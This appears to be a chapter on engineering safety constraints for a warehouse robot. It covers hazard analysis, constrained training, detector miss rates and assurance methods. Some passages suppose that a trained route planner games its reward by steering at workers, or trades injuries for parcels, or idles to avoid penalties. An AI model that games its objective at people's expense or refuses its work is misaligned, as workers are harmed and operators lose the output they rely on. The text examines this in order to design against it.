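| Strain injury, exhaustion or stress-related illness | The system sets a pace of work from which workers do not recover between shifts | The pace must let workers in every group recover before their next shift, however late the orders are | The system must detect it within a week and lower the pace, and the affected workers must get lighter duties until they recover |
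| Death or injury | Robots block a way out of the building | Ways out must stay clear of robots | One person must be able to push the robot aside within seconds |

For the last column, something other than the person detector has to report that the robot is too close, because a detector that missed the worker cannot. The week in the pace constraint is a placeholder, but the constraint needs some time limit, because strain that goes unnoticed for a year will already have harmed the workers. The words "however late the orders are" mean that the software may not speed up the workers to make up for slower robots.

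Analysts of a large system can refine a hazard by asking what someone has to control to prevent it. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, Leveson and Thomas list deceleration, acceleration and steering. One of the resulting constraints is that the aircraft must decelerate within a set number of seconds of landing, at a set minimum rate. The handbook marks both numbers "to be determined". Analysts can know which quantity needs a limit long before anyone can say what the limit should be. For the pace of work, the things to control are the picking rate, the walking distance, the breaks and the length of the shift. Later steps of the method examine who controls each of these and which of their commands could be dangerous.

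The handbook also has drafting rules. Three of them prevent most bad lists:

| Rule | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard does not contain the word "unsafe" | The robot drives at an unsafe speed | The robot approaches a blind corner faster than it could stop for a person standing behind it |
| A hazard does not name a component | The battery's cooling fan fails | The robot gives off flames or toxic smoke where people work |
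| A constraint does not name a solution | Robots must carry flashing lights | Workers must be able to tell that a robot is coming in time to step aside |

The word "unsafe" makes a hazard description circular, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means. Leveson and Thomas report that analysts who used such wording struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases. Naming the fan in a hazard draws attention away from other possible causes of the same fire, such as a punctured cell or a faulty charger. A worker facing a shelf will not see a flashing light, so a system could satisfy a constraint that names lights and still injure people. The handbook also advises grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because gaps are hard to spot in a list of sixty.

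A well-drafted list of hazards can still be incomplete. Leveson writes in her book that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that there is no right or wrong set, only the set that stakeholders agree is important to avoid. The list also depends on the system's surroundings. An automatic door in a building should open whenever someone asks, in case there is a fire, but the same door on a moving train must stay shut.

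### What a system must not do

Leveson argues in her slides that a system needs constraints even with a complete list of what it must do, because what software must not do is not the inverse of what it must do. She adds that most software requirements cover only nominal behaviour, meaning what happens when everything goes to plan.

Her example is a chemical reactor that needs cooling water whenever catalyst goes in. A list of duties would include opening the water valve and opening the catalyst valve, but a program could do both in the wrong order. The list lacks the constraint that the water valve must always open first.

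The loss of the Mars Polar Lander has the same structure. Let T mean that the lander has touched down and S that its descent engines are off. The software had to satisfy T ⇒ S, so that the engines would be off once the lander was down. The converse constraint, S ⇒ T, would have protected the craft by allowing the engines to be off, in this last stage of the descent, only if the lander was down. Neither statement follows from the other. Software that cuts the engines at 40 metres and leaves them off satisfies T ⇒ S, because the engines are off when the lander reaches the ground.

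This could happen without any part of the lander failing, because the software requirements did not mention the false signals that engineers expected from the magnetic sensors in its unfolding legs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the lander would have hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour. That is 22 metres per second, more than twice the limit in Herring and colleagues' example.

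This account is probably right, but it is an inference. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found compelling evidence of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. The board could not rule out other causes, such as a landing site that no lander would have survived or a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) has a separate section on the lack of telemetry during the descent. The lesson about requirements still holds, because the software was flawed whether or not the flaw destroyed the craft, and engineers corrected it for a later lander. It is harder to say whether a written constraint would have exposed the flaw, but it would at least have made someone ask how the software could detect that the lander was down.

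Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved seems to have known that the software would substitute a better-placed missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. "Use the missile with the clearest path" is a good functional requirement, but evidently no constraint prevented the software from replacing a dummy with a live missile.

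Training can make such gaps more dangerous. If engineers train the warehouse robot's route planner to maximise parcels per hour, its objective doesn't include anything the robot must avoid. Training may then produce a planner that steers the robot straight at workers, because they step aside and this saves time.

### Never, rarely, or not too much

Engineers can read the constraint "the robot must not come too close" in at least three ways, and each leads to a different test.

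The strictest reading of a safety constraint is that the hazard never occurs. If H is the set of hazardous states and s(t) is the state of the system at time t, then s(t) ∉ H for every t, also written □¬H. To prove this, control engineers look for a safe set, a collection of states that the system never leaves if it starts inside. For the robot, this might contain every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania with researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, describes this as the traditional view of safety in robotics and aerospace. Such a proof holds even in the worst case, but only under its assumptions, which might include that the floor is dry.

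A less strict reading limits the probability that the hazard occurs in a stated period:

P(the system enters H during period T) ≤ p

The probability p means very little unless the period it covers is stated. Suppose each robot enters the hazardous state once in ten million hours on average, and a warehouse runs fifty robots for 4,000 hours a year each, or 200,000 robot-hours in total. If the events are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one such event is about 2 per cent in a year and about 33 per cent in twenty years. The workshop participants considered probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warned that they may miss rare events and rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice.

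The remaining reading limits the expected cost, where "cost" means harm rather than money. Its usual home is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of decisions made step by step. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward r and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. The constrained version adds a cost c at each step and a limit d, and the task is to find the policy that will

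maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. If every entry into the hazard costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the total is the expected number of entries. The probability of at least one entry can't exceed that number, so a limit of 0.02 a year on the expected cost also keeps the yearly probability at or below 2 per cent.

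Weighting harms by severity needs more care. If a bruise counts as 1 and a broken leg as 100, an average limit of 1 a year treats one bruise every year and one broken leg every century as equally acceptable. Anyone who disagrees has to write a separate constraint for broken legs. Averaging over people is worse, because a limit on the mean strain of forty pickers allows one of them to ruin their back if the other thirty-nine are comfortable.

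The strictest reading can handle strain if the present state includes the past, even though strain seems to call for the expected-cost reading because it accumulates. Let L be the load that one worker has lifted over the last seven days. A computer can then check at each moment of the shift, for each worker, that L doesn't exceed its limit. This keeps a week of excessive lifting from being hidden in an average, but it doesn't cover everything in the pace constraint, since mental strain has no such simple measure.

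As a rule of thumb, a "never" constraint suits quantities the machine controls directly, such as its speed in a crowded aisle. A limit on probability suits anything that depends on a learned detector, because the detector will make errors. A limit on expected cost suits minor harms that people can tolerate in small amounts.

### A penalty is a price

Developers often put safety into training differently, by deducting points for bad events. Suppose the route planner earns 1 point per parcel and loses 100 for each contact with a worker. One policy delivers 10,000 parcels a week with no contact and scores 10,000. Another passes closer to people, delivers 10,120 parcels and hits one worker, so it scores 10,120 − 100 = 10,020. Training favors the second policy without any malfunction, because the 120 extra parcels earn more points than the contact loses.

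A larger penalty only increases the number of parcels needed to outweigh a contact. At 1,000 points per contact, the careful policy wins this comparison but loses to any policy that gains more than 1,000 parcels per extra contact. Under a constraint, the number of parcels doesn't affect whether a policy is allowed. A ban on contacts excludes the riskier policy, and so does a limit of one expected contact in ten years. The riskier policy's one contact a week is more than five hundred times that limit.

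A penalty could replace a constraint if somebody knew how large to make it. In a constrained Markov decision process, under fairly mild conditions, there is some penalty λ per unit of the constrained quantity at which the best permitted policy also maximises reward minus λ times that quantity. (In some cases the best policy has to choose at random between two others.) But λ depends on how many parcels an extra contact gains, which nobody knows before the robot and the layout exist, and it changes whenever they do. It may also be much higher in December than in March. A constraint lets people set the number of injuries in advance instead of discovering it after they choose a penalty. Workers and regulators can argue about that number, and the training algorithm can then find λ.

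A training algorithm usually meets constraints only approximately, in a simulator, and may break them many times while it learns. Penalties are still useful below the limit because they keep reducing harm after the constraint is met, much like the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. But they are a poor substitute for the limit itself. Making the penalty enormous does not help much, because a robot that loses a billion points for a contact may well learn to stay in its charging bay.

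### The robot that never moves

A robot that satisfies □¬H by never moving also satisfies the other two readings, because the hazard's probability and expected cost are both zero. One remedy, as with goals, is to specify, along with the constraints, what the robot must deliver.

Another remedy is to count mission failure as a loss. Leveson and Thomas include "loss of mission" in their sample list, and in Leveson's book the accidents listed for a spacecraft exploring an icy moon include failing to collect the scientific data. If the warehouse lists "orders do not reach customers" as a loss, an idle fleet is in a hazardous state. But late parcels and broken legs then appear in the same list, so someone has to rank them. Leveson's book gives an example of such a ranking for a robot that serviced the heat-resistant tiles of the Space Shuttle. The top level contains loss of the orbiter and crew,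 and death or serious injury in the processing facility. The next level contains injuries with lasting effects and damage that delays a launch. Minor injuries and damage to the robot itself are at the bottom.

The idle robot can also cause harm. It may block an exit, and workers have to carry the goods that it doesn't. A full set of constraints therefore rules out some evasions that a single constraint would allow.

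Excessive caution is harder to notice in a machine that mostly works. Thrust reversers help an aircraft slow down after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software locks them until the aircraft has landed. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the software detected landings partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. The wheels skimmed over water on the runway, and the reversers stayed locked while the aircraft ran off the end into a small hill. In Moscow in 2012, after a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the pilots of a Tupolev expected the reversers to deploy and applied high engine power. The reversers stayed shut, so the power drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. In both cases, the software enforced the constraint that the reversers must not deploy in the air, but it also needed to ensure that they were available on the ground.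 Participants in the Pennsylvania workshop were similarly concerned that AI systems may become less safe if their designers overestimate the worst case and make them too cautious.

### When constraints conflict

Sensible safety constraints can conflict. Suppose a worker steps out in front of the robot while a forklift follows close behind it. The robot must stop before it reaches the worker, but it must not brake so sharply that the forklift cannot avoid hitting it. If the gaps are short enough, no action satisfies both constraints.

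Some conflicts between constraints disappear once the writer states when each one applies. In the handbook, an aircraft must decelerate promptly after landing or after the crew abandons a take-off. During take-off, it must not decelerate once it has passed V1, the speed beyond which it is too late to stop on the runway. These constraints do not conflict as long as the crew and the software agree on which situation they are in.

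The forklift problem needs a different solution, and the best one is to handle it outside the robot. Leveson advises engineers to try first to eliminate hazards at the level of the whole system. The warehouse could require every vehicle to keep enough distance to stop if the one ahead brakes fully. The robot could then always brake for people, and the vehicle behind would be responsible for avoiding a collision. This rule takes up floor space and slows traffic, so engineers have reason to find the conflict before anyone lays out the aisles.

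If a conflict remains, the writer can add an exception. Train doors must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must also be able to escape from a burning train between stations. Leveson's version of the platform constraint therefore ends "unless emergency exists", and the evacuation constraint still requires the train to be stationary. Air traffic control has a constraint with a looser exception, which says controllers must not direct aircraft into restricted airspace "unless avoiding a greater hazard". An experienced controller can probably judge which hazard is greater, but a program needs an explicit ranking. Exceptions that depend on a learned detector carry a further risk. If a robot may brake sharply when a person is ahead, it has only the detector's output to go on, so every false alarm also triggers the exception.

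Another option is to rank the constraints strictly. The robot keeps only the actions that do best on the top constraint, then uses the next constraint to choose among them. This works well for ranking people above parcels, but badly for the worker and the forklift driver, because a trivial reduction in the risk to whoever ranks higher would justify any risk to the other. When the conflict is between people, it is fairer to compare how likely and how severe each injury would be, whoever is in front.

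*Science of Safe AI* points out that safety objectives may be impossible to compare, and calls for methods that can reason over *partial orders*, which rank some pairs and leave others unranked. A broken leg is worse than a bruise, and a bruise is worse than a dented box, but there may be no clear answer to whether a bruise is worse than slightly faster wear on somebody's shoulder over a year. The robot still has to act when it meets an unranked pair, so whoever writes the requirements must also supply a default, such as the action that is easiest to reverse. The workshop presents all this as a research question and offers no finished method.

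Even when a safety constraint is clear, a system can receive conflicting orders about how to meet it. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the ground controller and TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on board, gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Both instructions were meant to keep the aircraft apart. Leveson suggests that designers may have to mandate how a pilot chooses between them. A warehouse with central traffic software needs a similar rule for when a robot brakes for a person just as the software orders it to clear the aisle.

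Whatever the method, someone has to accept the hazards that remain. A policy in Leveson's book, similar to NASA's usual one, requires the design to eliminate or reduce every hazard that could injure people or damage the orbiter. For hazards that could at most damage the robot or objects around it, the policy requires only a reasonable effort. If the engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, they must document the analysis and the trade-offs and present them to the customer for acceptance. An identifiable person then decides how to resolve a conflict between constraints.

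New conflicts also appear during design. The tile robot had a long arm that could tip it over. A very heavy base would prevent this, but the robot would then hit people harder and be difficult to push aside in an emergency. A wide base would not fit, because the building limited the robot to 2.5 by 1.1 metres. Leveson therefore considers stabiliser legs, which add two constraints that nobody could have written before the legs were proposed: the arm must never extend unless the legs are out, and the base must never move while the legs are out.

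### Constraint, loss term or architecture

The workshop in Pennsylvania also discussed whether safety in a learning system belongs in a constraint, a term of the loss function, or the architecture. *Science of Safe AI* summarises a day of discussion and reports no experiments. It does not choose between these options, but it shows that different fields favour different approaches. Machine learning researchers mostly build safety into training, for instance by using deliberately disturbed inputs, though some also train under explicit constraints. Control engineers start from safe sets. Others rely on architecture, such as a larger pipeline that isolates the harm a model might do, or a "shield" that enforces stated properties while the system runs.

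Engineers could use all of these methods in the warehouse at once. They could train the planner under a limit on expected contacts, deduct points for near misses, and add a separate, simple controller that brakes regardless of the planner's output. The word "constraint" has two meanings here. It can mean a limit inside a training algorithm, which is a technique, like the penalty and the extra controller. It can also mean the requirement not to come too close to a worker, which all three techniques have to meet and which people can write before choosing among them.

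The workshop's report says that safety must be more than "an afterthought or static constraint", which is fair criticism of a limit that someone writes once and never revisits. For the collision constraint, architecture has an advantage over the other two, because a simple brake controller still works when training has gone wrong, and engineers can test it without the planner. But the controller can fail if its own sensing is poor, as the thrust reversers showed. It also can't protect the workers' shoulders unless somebody measures the load on them.

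## Turning constraints into requirements for a learned component

Developers cannot test a trained detection model against the constraint on dangerous contact between robots and workers, because the constraint concerns the robot's physical behavior and the model only produces outputs. They need a requirement on those outputs, such as how far away the model must detect a worker and how often it may miss one. Developers can derive this requirement from the constraint using the later steps of STPA, the hazard analysis method behind the constraint.

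### Who controls what

Analysts begin by drawing a *control structure*, a diagram of what controls what. Each controller sends commands, or control actions, to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. It selects commands using a *process model*, its stored picture of that thing's state. In a human controller, this is a mental model. Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's wheel brakes as their main example. The crew can brake manually or arm an automatic brake controller, which relies on wheel speeds and on switches that detect weight on the wheels.

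The diagram shows functions rather than wiring, so analysts can draw it before anyone has chosen the hardware. They give each controller responsibilities that together enforce the constraints. Then they identify the information each controller needs to carry out its responsibilities, and the feedback that would provide it. For example, a controller that has to prevent skids needs the wheel speeds to detect when the aircraft is skidding. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, and analysts do not assume that the command will be obeyed.

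In the warehouse, managers set delivery targets for the scheduling software. The software sends routes to the robots and picking rates to the workers, and a brake controller on each robot commands its brakes. The detector only provides feedback to the brake controller, so its requirements concern what it reports and when. The scheduling software is a controller, so its requirements concern the commands it may give, whether or not it learned from data how to choose them.

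Drawing the diagram also shows that nothing yet carries information about strain from the workers back to the software that sets their pace. The monthly survey suggested for the health goal would supply some, but too slowly, because the constraint requires the system to detect excessive strain within a week.

### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which this can happen. In the warehouse they might look like this:

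| Command | Not given | Given when it should not be | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake command from the brake controller | The controller does not brake for a worker in the robot's path | It brakes hard while a forklift is following too closely to stop | It brakes only when the worker is already too close | It releases the brakes while the worker is still in the path |
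| Picking rate from the scheduling software | The software does not lower the rate for a worker who has reached the weekly load limit | It raises the rate to make up for slower robots | It lowers the rate a month after strain appears | It keeps up a peak-season rate for too many weeks |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but this applies only to the kinds of error. An analyst still has to identify the contexts, such as the one with the forklift. An entry should not include causes, and neither should the wording of a hazard. For example, "the controller brakes during a normal take-off" is correct, whereas "the controller brakes because it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is not.

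Inverting each entry gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the software must not raise the picking rate to make up for slower robots. A tester can check this directly by simulating a day when the robots run slowly.

A large system has hundreds of commands and many contexts for each, so analysts have reason to try language models. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to help apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged the chatbot too unreliable to work without a human, but found that a well-designed collaboration might outperform human experts. Two cases with a 2023 chatbot provide limited evidence about current models. A more useful trial would compare analysts working with and without a model, counting the dangerous contexts they find and the false ones they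 have to review.

### How far away must the detector report a worker?

Next, the analysts trace each unsafe control action back to its possible causes. Many of these causes involve a process model that does not match reality. In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an aircraft's anti-skid system briefly brings the measured wheel speed to zero during landing. The brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

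The robot's brake controller may fail to brake because its process model wrongly shows a clear aisle. The worker may be behind a shelf, the lens may be dirty, the detector may miss the worker or report too late, or the controller may have discarded a correct report as a probable false alarm. The robot may also fail to stop because its brakes are worn, even if the controller sends the right command. These causes call for requirements on different parts of the system, and those requirements must be compatible.

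For the detector, the central quantity is distance. Let v be the robot's speed, r the time from detection to the start of braking, a the deceleration, u the speed of a worker walking towards the robot, and m a safety margin. The detector must report the worker before the gap between them falls to

d = vr + v²/2a + u(r + v/a) + m

The robot travels at 2 metres per second. Suppose it starts braking half a second after detection and slows at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 2 metres and 1.5 seconds to stop. In that time, a worker approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres. With a margin of 0.5 metres, the total is 4.9 metres.

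If the shelves let people come into view at 6.7 metres, the calculation places demands on several parts of the warehouse:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Aisle layout | A worker in the robot's path must be visible from at least 6.7 metres |
| Detector | It must report the worker before the gap falls to 4.9 metres |
| Brake controller and brakes | They must start to slow the robot within 0.5 seconds of the report, and slow it by at least 2 metres per second squared |
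| Site rules | Nobody may run in the aisles |

The last row protects a *domain assumption*, a claim about the world outside the machine that a requirement relies on. A worker who runs at 3 metres per second covers 4.5 metres while the robot stops, which raises the necessary distance to 7 metres. A wet floor that halves the deceleration raises it to 7.5 metres. In both cases the robot would have to start reacting before the worker came into view, which no detector can make possible, however much data it is trained on. A warehouse where people run or floors get wet needs slower robots or longer sight lines.

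### Why average accuracy is not a safety requirement

The robot and the worker approach each other at 3.6 metres per second, so the gap shrinks from 6.7 to 4.9 metres in half a second. At ten frames per second, the detector has five images in which to find the worker.

Suppose the detector misses the worker in 5 per cent of images. If its errors are independent, it misses the worker in all five images of an encounter with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. With 1,000 encounters a day in the warehouse, that happens once in about nine years. If the detector has the same average accuracy but its errors are fully correlated, missing the worker in one image means missing them in all five. That has a probability of 5 in 100, so it happens about 50 times a day.

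Real detectors fall between these extremes. A worker moves only 16 centimetres between one image and the next, so the glare or dark overalls that caused one miss will probably still be there. Even if the detector misses the worker in all five images, it may detect them in a later one soon enough to prevent injury. A report that comes 0.1 seconds late uses up 0.36 metres of the half-metre margin. If the report came 0.2 seconds late and the worker kept walking, the robot would touch them at about a quarter of a metre per second, and longer delays would make the contact harder.

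A detector with a higher average miss rate can be safer. For example, one detector might miss every kneeling worker, who account for 1 encounter in 100, and miss everyone else in 4 per cent of images. Its average miss rate would be about 5 per cent, and it would fail to report ten workers a day in time. Another detector might miss 20 per cent of all images, but if its errors were independent from one image to the next, it would fail to report a worker in time only about once in three days.

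The average also depends on which images the testers choose. If 99 images out of 100 show nobody, a detector that never reports anyone is 99 per cent accurate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true figure would be 90.7 per cent.

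Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to a formal description of the operating domain and drawing test cases in proportion to them. This gives an unbiased average miss rate, but only about one encounter in 100 in a representative set would involve a kneeling worker, which may be too few to measure the miss rate for kneeling workers. For a safety requirement, testers can collect extra images of kneeling workers and report that miss rate separately. They then need the true proportions only to calculate the total risk.

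Misses are also only half of the problem, because a robot that brakes for nothing delivers late and may cause a collision behind it. Suppose the detector reports a non-existent person in 1 image in 1,000. The brake controller can ignore isolated reports, at a price. The figures below assume independent errors and the original miss rate of 5 per cent:

| The robot brakes after | Workers not reported in time, whole warehouse | False stops, each robot |
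|---|---|---|
| One report | Once in nine years | Every 100 seconds |
| Two reports within five images | Once a month | Every 7 hours |
| Two reports in a row | Three a day | Every 28 hours |

The detector is the same in every row. An engineer who changed the braking rule from one report to two consecutive reports, perhaps late in the project to stop the nuisance braking, would make dangerous misses about nine thousand times more frequent. A requirement for the detector must therefore state the braking rule it assumes.

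### Where the numbers come from

AMLAS, an assurance method from the University of York, gives engineers a procedure for writing safety requirements for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deploying the model. Each stage ends in a written argument backed by evidence. Engineers must already have the system's safety requirements and acceptance criteria, because AMLAS does not produce them.

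The first stage allocates a requirement to the learned component without mentioning any learning technique. In the guidance's example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The second stage restates this requirement in terms of the model's outputs. The model marks each pedestrian with a box on an image, and the box may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.

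Hawkins and colleagues always ask for two kinds of requirement. *Performance* requirements set numerical thresholds. In the example, positions must be within 5 pixels of the truth, and the component must identify anyone in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. *Robustness* requirements state the variations under which these thresholds must still be met, such as the range of lighting and any body pose. They also warn that errors of the same kind can have different consequences. For example, a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than one that reads it as 70.

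The example's weak point is the figure of 0.93, because nothing connects it to a number of injured pedestrians. It is only an illustration, but other engineers have reused it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people who had not developed it. They kept the 93 per cent figure and confirmed it empirically, in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. Such tests can show that the figure is workable in the simulator, but it is still not derived from an acceptable rate of collisions.

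SMIRK's requirement for sequences of images is closer to what a braking system requires. In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, taken at ten per second, the detector must detect the pedestrian in at least four images. A separate requirement allows it to miss 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. If it missed that many and the errors were independent, only about 96 per cent of sequences would pass, so the sequence requirement is stricter.

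The project also shows that a robustness requirement can become narrower or broader during drafting. Borg and colleagues narrowed "any pose" to upright poses, so SMIRK has no requirement to detect a person lying in the road. Colleagues who inspected the draft added requirements to detect pedestrians of any size and appearance. In the warehouse, narrowing the requirement to upright poses would leave out the kneeling worker, which would be acceptable only if something else kept people from kneeling in front of robots.

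The safety goal is a better source for the warehouse's number. It allows the hazard once in ten million hours of operation. Fifty robots run a combined 200,000 hours a year, so the fleet may enter the hazardous state once in 50 years. At 1,000 encounters every day, this is once in about 18 million encounters. A detector with no backup would have to meet that figure alone, and even the one with independent errors, which fails once in 3.2 million encounters, fails nearly six times too often.

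Now suppose that a separate laser scanner stops the robot in all but 1 in 1,000 of the encounters in which the detector fails. The detector may then fail once in 18,000. AMLAS allows for this, because components that do not rely on learning can reduce the burden on one that does. But the 1 in 1,000 has to hold for precisely those encounters that defeat the detector, and dark clothing may be difficult for both devices. With that assumption recorded, the requirement might read:

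> For workers who are standing, walking, kneeling, carrying a load or partly hidden, in each listed kind of lighting, the detector shall report the worker in at least one of the five images before the gap falls to 4.9 metres, in all but 1 in 18,000 encounters of that kind.

With the last three words, good results for standing workers can't make up for bad ones for kneeling workers. Without them, the detector could fail in 1 in 180 encounters with kneeling workers and still meet the overall figure, as long as it never missed anyone else. The people who kneel to restock the lowest shelves would then bear all of the risk.

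### Borrowing a threshold from human sight

A requirement of this kind must state the limits of each condition it covers. No camera works in "all lighting", and "normal lighting" is too vague to test. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base these limits on human performance. They argue that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the model's decision either.

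Researchers asked about 2,000 people to recognise cars in pictures that software had altered with frost, blur, noise or one of five other effects. They measured each effect on a scale that starts at 0, for no visible loss of quality, and estimated how far it could go before people did worse. For frost the limit was 0.84, so the first requirement is that the model's accuracy must not fall under any amount of frost up to 0.84. The second requirement, consistency, is that the model must keep giving the same answers as it did for the unaltered pictures, right or wrong. Its limit for frost was 0.91.

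None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but some shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when the researchers added noise. The pass mark is also peculiar, because it requires the measured loss plus a statistical margin to be zero or less. A model that did exactly as well on altered pictures as on clean ones would therefore normally fail. Other shortfalls were substantial, and one model that worked on very small pictures lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed.

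The limits apply only to the kind of pictures used to derive them, and Hu and colleagues found different values for another image collection. Recognising a car in a photograph is also easier than locating a moving person from a robot. A warehouse would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. The results could justify a limit on dimness or blur but not a miss rate, because the number of workers a robot may fail to detect can't be derived from people's tolerance for frost in a picture.

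### Requirements for the training data

Developers convey what they want largely through examples, so a requirement for the model implies requirements for its data. Hawkins and colleagues group these under four properties. *Relevance* means that the images match the operating domain. If the robot's camera sits 40 centimetres above the floor, photographs taken at eye level are poor training data. *Completeness* means that the images cover every condition in the requirement. If it specifies five postures and four kinds of lighting, the data must include all twenty combinations. *Accuracy* concerns the labels, such as where annotators draw the box around a worker half hidden by a pallet. *Balance* concerns the share of each kind of example in the data.

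Two medical cases in the guidance suggest how much data requirements matter. In one, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when researchers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three eye specialists with labels the same specialists settled by adjudication. In the other, men made up 93.6 per cent of the patients whose records were used to train a model to detect acute kidney failure. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed this before training.

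The guidance calls for three separate data sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which must not influence training in any way. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, also requires engineers to link each AI safety requirement to its data requirements in both directions, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). If a robot later hits a kneeling worker, investigators can use these links to find the images that were supposed to prevent it. If someone deletes those images to save space, engineers can see which requirement depended on them.

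Simulated images make completeness easier to achieve, because software can generate a thousand images of kneeling workers overnight. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated images are least valid as negative examples, which show things other than people. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, so it can't be used to test how a detector will respond to others. They also found that the formula for choosing among trained models encodes essential trade-offs, on which the whole team has to agree. In effect, whoever writes the formula decides how many false stops to accept in order to avoid missing one pedestrian.

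SMIRK's operating domain was a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these easy conditions, the safety case for its learned component was large, and AMLAS prescribes 34 items of evidence. Systems for real roads and warehouses would need more evidence.

### Monitors and fallbacks

Some inputs will differ from anything in the training data, so engineers often add a *runtime monitor*, which checks the system while it runs, and a fallback for when a check fails. SMIRK has two such checks. One compares each camera image with the training data and rejects unfamiliar images. The other applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. If either check fails, the car does not brake.

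That fallback follows from the hazard analysis, although it may seem backwards. SMIRK assists a human driver, so a false alarm is harder to correct than a miss. The warehouse robot has no driver, so an unfamiliar image should make it slow down. If an engineer copied SMIRK's monitor without repeating the analysis, the robot would keep driving when it encountered an unfamiliar image.

Monitors need their own requirements, especially when they are also learned components. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm use ISO/PAS 8800 to write some for a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned module checks that the car is on a suitable road. It may mistake a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway and offer the feature there. Under ISO 26262, they rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of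 6, which is too low for any integrity level. But ISO 21448, the companion standard that covers harm without a malfunction, requires a further assessment of the risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero.

Under the specification, engineers derive AI safety requirements from sources including the requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its inputs, desirable properties such as robustness, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for the motorway module. Its accuracy must fall by less than 1 per cent when the satellite position is wrong by 5 metres, and must differ by no more than 2 per cent between urban, suburban and rural areas. At least five times a second, it must compute a confidence score for the car being inside the operating domain. If the score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the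 driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second.

These numbers illustrate the method and do not come from a trial, and two of the requirements are poorly matched. The module must classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If it classifies the road as often as it computes its confidence, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and the 99 per cent requirement would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The driver's protection therefore comes from the ten-hour limit, and the percentage adds almost nothing to it.

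Abbaspour and colleagues would test the finished module against a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk were too high, they would tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This works only if the module gives low confidence scores when it is wrong. If it is wrong about the neighbouring road but reports high confidence, its output will pass either threshold. Raising the threshold also makes the feature unavailable more often.

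### Demanding nothing of the AI

This effort is necessary only if safety depends on the learned component. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that engineers should first try to design the system so that its safety does not depend on that component. Other researchers showed more than thirty years ago that testing alone cannot establish the reliability that safety-critical software needs. Engineers who want to trust the AI itself must therefore analyse its inner workings, which rules out many of the most capable models. Winther and Fredriksen would leave the AI as a black box and put the constraint on a simple, conventional guard around it.

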